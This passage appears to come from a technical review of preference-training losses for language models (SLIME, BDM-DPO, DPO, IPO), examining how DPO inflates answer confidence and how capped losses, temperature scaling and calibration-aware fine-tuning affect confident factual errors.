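| Version | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the anchor | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| Without the floor | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the soft margin | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the hard margin | 5.90 | 12.4 |

Only the anchor's effect on MT-Bench is clearly larger than the likely noise. Lowering the floor's exponent from 2.5 to 2 reduced the score to 5.76, but lowering it further to 1.5 gave 5.86, and raising it to 3 gave 5.66. This suggests that differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. If most of the gain comes from the anchor, DPO or SimPO with a supervised term might do as well with fewer settings to tune, but the experiments did not include either combination.

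Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's low scores to "unlearning", meaning that training made good responses less likely while widening the gap. But they report only benchmark scores, not likelihoods, so the results don't show whether chosen responses became less likely under SimPO or whether SLIME prevented this.

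## BDM-DPO: capping the gap to limit overconfidence

SLIME's ranking loss stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches 1.5 nats per token. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO (BDM-DPO), which also limits the gap, but does so in DPO's loss and aims to reduce the number of false answers that a model gives with near-certainty after preference training.

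### Two kinds of confidence

Preference confidence is σ(u), the probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. A target margin inflates this kind of confidence, as in Llama 2's reward model. Answer confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO fits only preference confidence to the data.

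Even perfectly calibrated preference confidence can produce extreme answer confidence. Suppose the reference model gives two one-word answers, A and B, a probability of 50% each, and 75% of annotators prefer A. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimum has σ(u) = 75%, which matches the annotators. To reach it, the log-odds of A over B must rise by log 3 / 0.1, or about 11, which multiplies the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000. The policy then answers A 99.998% of the time. In this example, the two kinds of confidence are equal only when β = 1. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference collapse" when a policy favours the chosen response by more than people do.

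Most preference data contain long responses, and a shift of 11 nats over 200 tokens is only 0.055 nats per token. A change in confidence on short factual questions must therefore come from how training generalises. Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the trained model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

Ordinary next-token training has a built-in correction for overconfidence. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% of them, it could reduce its cross-entropy loss by lowering its confidence on those questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They conjecture that base models learn the adjustments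 that are easy to make. DPO's loss is not linked to answer confidence in this way.

### Confident errors in five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions from the public collections PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this mean was at least 95%. Each cell in the table gives the base model's value first and the tuned model's second. The fourth column, calculated from their counts, shows what share of the answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong.

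| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Wrong when confident | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3%, 41.6% | 97, 1,366 | 3.9%, 24.8% | 0.097, 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9%, 37.9% | 50, 1,768 | 2.6%, 25.6% | 0.042, 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 45.6% | 38, 596 | 2.6%, 10.7% | 0.018, 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7%, 47.6% | 56, 560 | 3.2%, 10.5% | 0.017, 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0%, 43.4% | 104, 2,061 | 3.7%, 23.5% | 0.066, 0.371 |

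Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the tuned models gave more confident answers overall. Llama's confident correct answers also rose, from 1,406 to 4,996. The fourth column adjusts for this increase and shows errors becoming about 3 to 10 times as common. The tuned models were overconfident at this level, where the base models' confidence had been roughly justified.

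Lower accuracy also contributed to the rise in ECE. Llama's ECE rose by 24 points on a 100-point scale and its accuracy fell by 10, so higher confidence probably explains a little over half of the rise. The confidence measure also overstates the probability of long answers. If each token in a four-token answer has a probability of 95%, the answer counts as 95% confident, although the probability of the whole answer is 81%.

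Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed that 98.6% were false statements rather than faults in the automatic marking.

### How much comes from the chat template

Huang and colleagues prompted the tuned models through a chat template, the standard text that marks the user's and the model's turns, but gave the base models worked examples in plain text. Because of this difference, they retested three tuned models without the template. The last column is calculated from their counts.

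| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral.) Huang and colleagues' table shows that removing the template eliminated between 49% and 85% of the increase, which seems to contradict their conclusion that changes to the models' weights account for most of it. The plain prompt in the appendix also lacks the worked examples that the base models saw, so some of the remaining increase could still be an effect of the prompt.

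A large format effect would fit other evidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

The exact multiples are also uncertain. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768 in the main comparison but from 92 to 924 in this one.

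### Supervised tuning or the preference loss

Instruction-tuned models have usually had both supervised and preference training. To separate the effects of the two, Huang and colleagues tested published checkpoints from each stage of Tulu 3, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The final stage is reinforcement learning with rewards for outputs that a program can verify, such as correct answers to maths problems.

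| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong when confident | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Supervised tuning caused the largest proportional increase in confident errors, multiplying them by 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO. DPO added the largest number, 363 of the 789 extra errors. The preference loss therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the increase, but less than half. This estimate is rough because each stage used new data as well as a new loss, and the DPO stage used the length-normalised version.

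In a second series, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. DPO therefore appears responsible for almost all of the overconfidence, but the supervised model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and the variety of possible wordings lowered its average token probability. With a threshold of 80% instead of 95%, it made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Huang and colleagues use first-token entropy to avoid the problem of length, but that measure also has a weakness here, because a sentence may begin with "The" whatever the answer is.

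Nakkiran and colleagues avoided both problems on a similar series of Mistral models. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and supervised models were better calibrated. This result is stronger evidence against DPO than the jump from 13 to 655.

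### The capped loss

BDM-DPO replaces DPO's score gap u with the smaller of u and a ceiling:

loss = −log σ(min(u, M)), with M = M₀ × e^(−γH / log V)

H is the entropy of the reference model's first token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The main text sets M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, though several tests used 3.0 and 2. Below the ceiling, the loss and its gradient are the same as DPO's. Above it, the gradient is zero, so training neither widens nor narrows the gap.

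The table gives the ceiling for Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens when the reference model spreads its probability evenly over a given number of possible first tokens.

| Equally likely first tokens | Ceiling | Preference confidence at the ceiling | DPO's gradient weight there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 32,768 | 1.40 | 80% | 0.20 |

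The lower ceiling for uncertain prompts is meant to stop the policy from becoming confident where the reference model lacks knowledge. For long responses, though, first-token entropy mostly reflects how many ways the response could begin, so a request for a poem could get a lower ceiling than a factual question that the model cannot answer.

The ceiling affects only pairs on which DPO's gradient is already small, so it should matter most in long training runs, where many small updates add up. Huang and colleagues justify the ceiling with a theorem based on the fact that DPO's gradient never reaches zero at a finite gap. They argue that this persistent gradient drives the probability of the first token towards 1. Their argument concerns the training pairs, so experiments are needed to test whether wider gaps on those pairs raise confidence in false answers to other questions.

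### Results over ten passes

In the main test, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, repeated up to ten times. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors on the 22,267 questions and was 47.8% accurate.

| Passes over the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, BDM-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, BDM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
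| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The largest reduction was 850 errors, or 35.3%, after eight passes. BDM-DPO's accuracy also stayed steady, while DPO's fell by almost five points by the tenth pass. After ten passes, the BDM-DPO model scored 62.7% on MMLU and the DPO model scored 61.8%. The paper does not report win rates, so the cap's effect on the quality of chat responses is unknown.

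Most of the benefit came from preventing damage from overtraining. Stopping DPO after one pass would have avoided 779 of the 850 errors without lowering accuracy. After one pass, BDM-DPO made only 39 fewer errors than DPO, a 2.4% reduction. The cap also did not undo the effects of earlier tuning, since even its best result, 1,480 errors, is about 15 times the base model's 97.

After ten passes, the ECE was 0.410 for DPO and 0.363 for BDM-DPO, so the capped model was still badly overconfident. How the ECE changed during training is unclear, because for what appear to be the same one-pass models, the paper gives 0.282 and 0.279 in one table and 0.377 and 0.362 in another.

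Simpler changes did nearly as well as BDM-DPO in short runs. After one pass with β raised from 0.1 to 0.2, plain DPO made 1,595 confident errors and BDM-DPO made 1,593. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, DPO made 153 confident errors, the version with a fixed cap made 142, and nine versions with an entropy-dependent cap each made between 138 and 143, so making the cap depend on entropy had no clear benefit. SimPO made 1,687 confident errors on the full set after one pass and lost 2.4 points of accuracy.

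Huang and colleagues ran the ten-pass test only on Mistral. They trained the supervised Tulu 3 checkpoint for two passes, and it made 132 confident errors with DPO and 94 with the cap. On Qwen3-8B, DPO did not widen the gap between the top two first tokens much, and the capped version made about 3% more confident errors than DPO.

### A case in which DPO lowered ECE

Preference training doesn't always raise ECE. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on data from seven tasks, including yes-or-no questions, school maths and trivia, then tested it on the same tasks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For the others, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

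| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in DPO's ECE to higher accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, so accuracy can explain most of the fall but probably not all. But the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so the experiment shows little about what DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

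### Repairing calibration after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. Developers use questions with known answers to choose a new temperature T for the model. In the earlier example with two answers, T = 10 would bring the model's confidence from 99.998% back to 75%. The model's top answer stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change.

In calibration-aware fine-tuning, Xiao and colleagues train the finished model on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, using the standard cross-entropy loss. They used 3,000 questions and compared the result with temperature scaling and with label smoothing, which moves some of each training label's probability to the wrong options. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same three datasets, with ECE on a fourth, unseen dataset in brackets.

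| Model | After DPO or RLHF | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 (0.121) | 0.113 (0.068) | 0.190 (0.101) | 0.024 (0.069) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 (0.085) | 0.060 (0.022) | 0.122 (0.082) | 0.038 (0.033) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 (0.133) | 0.067 (0.116) | 0.101 (0.050) | 0.054 (0.023) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 (0.132) | 0.080 (0.099) | 0.187 (0.112) | 0.065 (0.042) |

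Fine-tuning had the lowest ECE on familiar datasets for all four models. On the unseen dataset, temperature scaling did better for Vicuna and equally well for Tulu 3. Fine-tuning did little harm to the models' chat responses, changing win rates on AlpacaEval by at most 1.3 points. The reductions in ECE are much larger than BDM-DPO's, but they were measured on multiple-choice questions, while Huang and colleagues tested free-form answers.

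The supervised training in the Qwen3-4B experiment is the closest counterpart for free-form answers. On maths and trivia, this training used the model's own correct solutions. Training on the original maths solutions instead cut maths accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reinforcement-learning reward that makes agreement among a model's sampled answers a better sign of correctness.

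Methods that don't change the model's weights removed fewer confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested five such methods, including prompts that encourage the model to admit uncertainty and a second turn in which it checks its answer. Among settings that kept at least 97% of correct answers, none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors.

### Whether a finite target improves calibration

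IPO and the hinge loss don't offer the same protection as BDM-DPO. They also stop widening the gap at a finite target, but that target can still be large enough to make the model far too confident in its answer. The table gives the probability of A at each loss's optimum for the earlier example of two one-word answers that start at 50% each.

| Loss | 75% prefer A | Everyone prefers A |
|---|---|---|
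| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.998% | approaches 100% |
| BDM-DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.998% | over 99.999% |
| Hinge with reference, β = 0.05, target 1 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 92% | 99.3% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 56% | 62% |

The ceiling in BDM-DPO has no effect in the first column, because DPO's optimal score gap is only 1.1. IPO gives moderate probabilities, but they depend on τ, and neither setting in the table gives 75%.

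In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) show that DPO's gap grows with the logarithm of training time. They also soften SimPO's labels by 5%, as cDPO does for DPO, which creates a finite optimum at a gap of about 29 nats per token. The targets tuned for SimPO were below 1, so training is unlikely to come close to this optimum. Training with the smoothed loss gave the highest average score on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions but does not measure calibration.

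No published experiment appears to compare the ECE of IPO or a hinge loss with DPO's. Mohri and Zhong proved an advantage for IPO and the cubic hinge, but it concerns the order of responses. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares IPO with DPO by accuracy on school maths, where IPO's lead of 52.4% to 49.8% was not statistically significant. The closest evidence on preference confidence comes from MMPO, whose soft labels give each pair a finite target and lowered ECE. The closest evidence on answer confidence comes from BDM-DPO, which, like the hinge loss, has no gradient beyond its limit. A fair comparison would need to vary β or τ for every loss, since doubling β alone brought DPO's confident errors almost level with BDM-DPO's.
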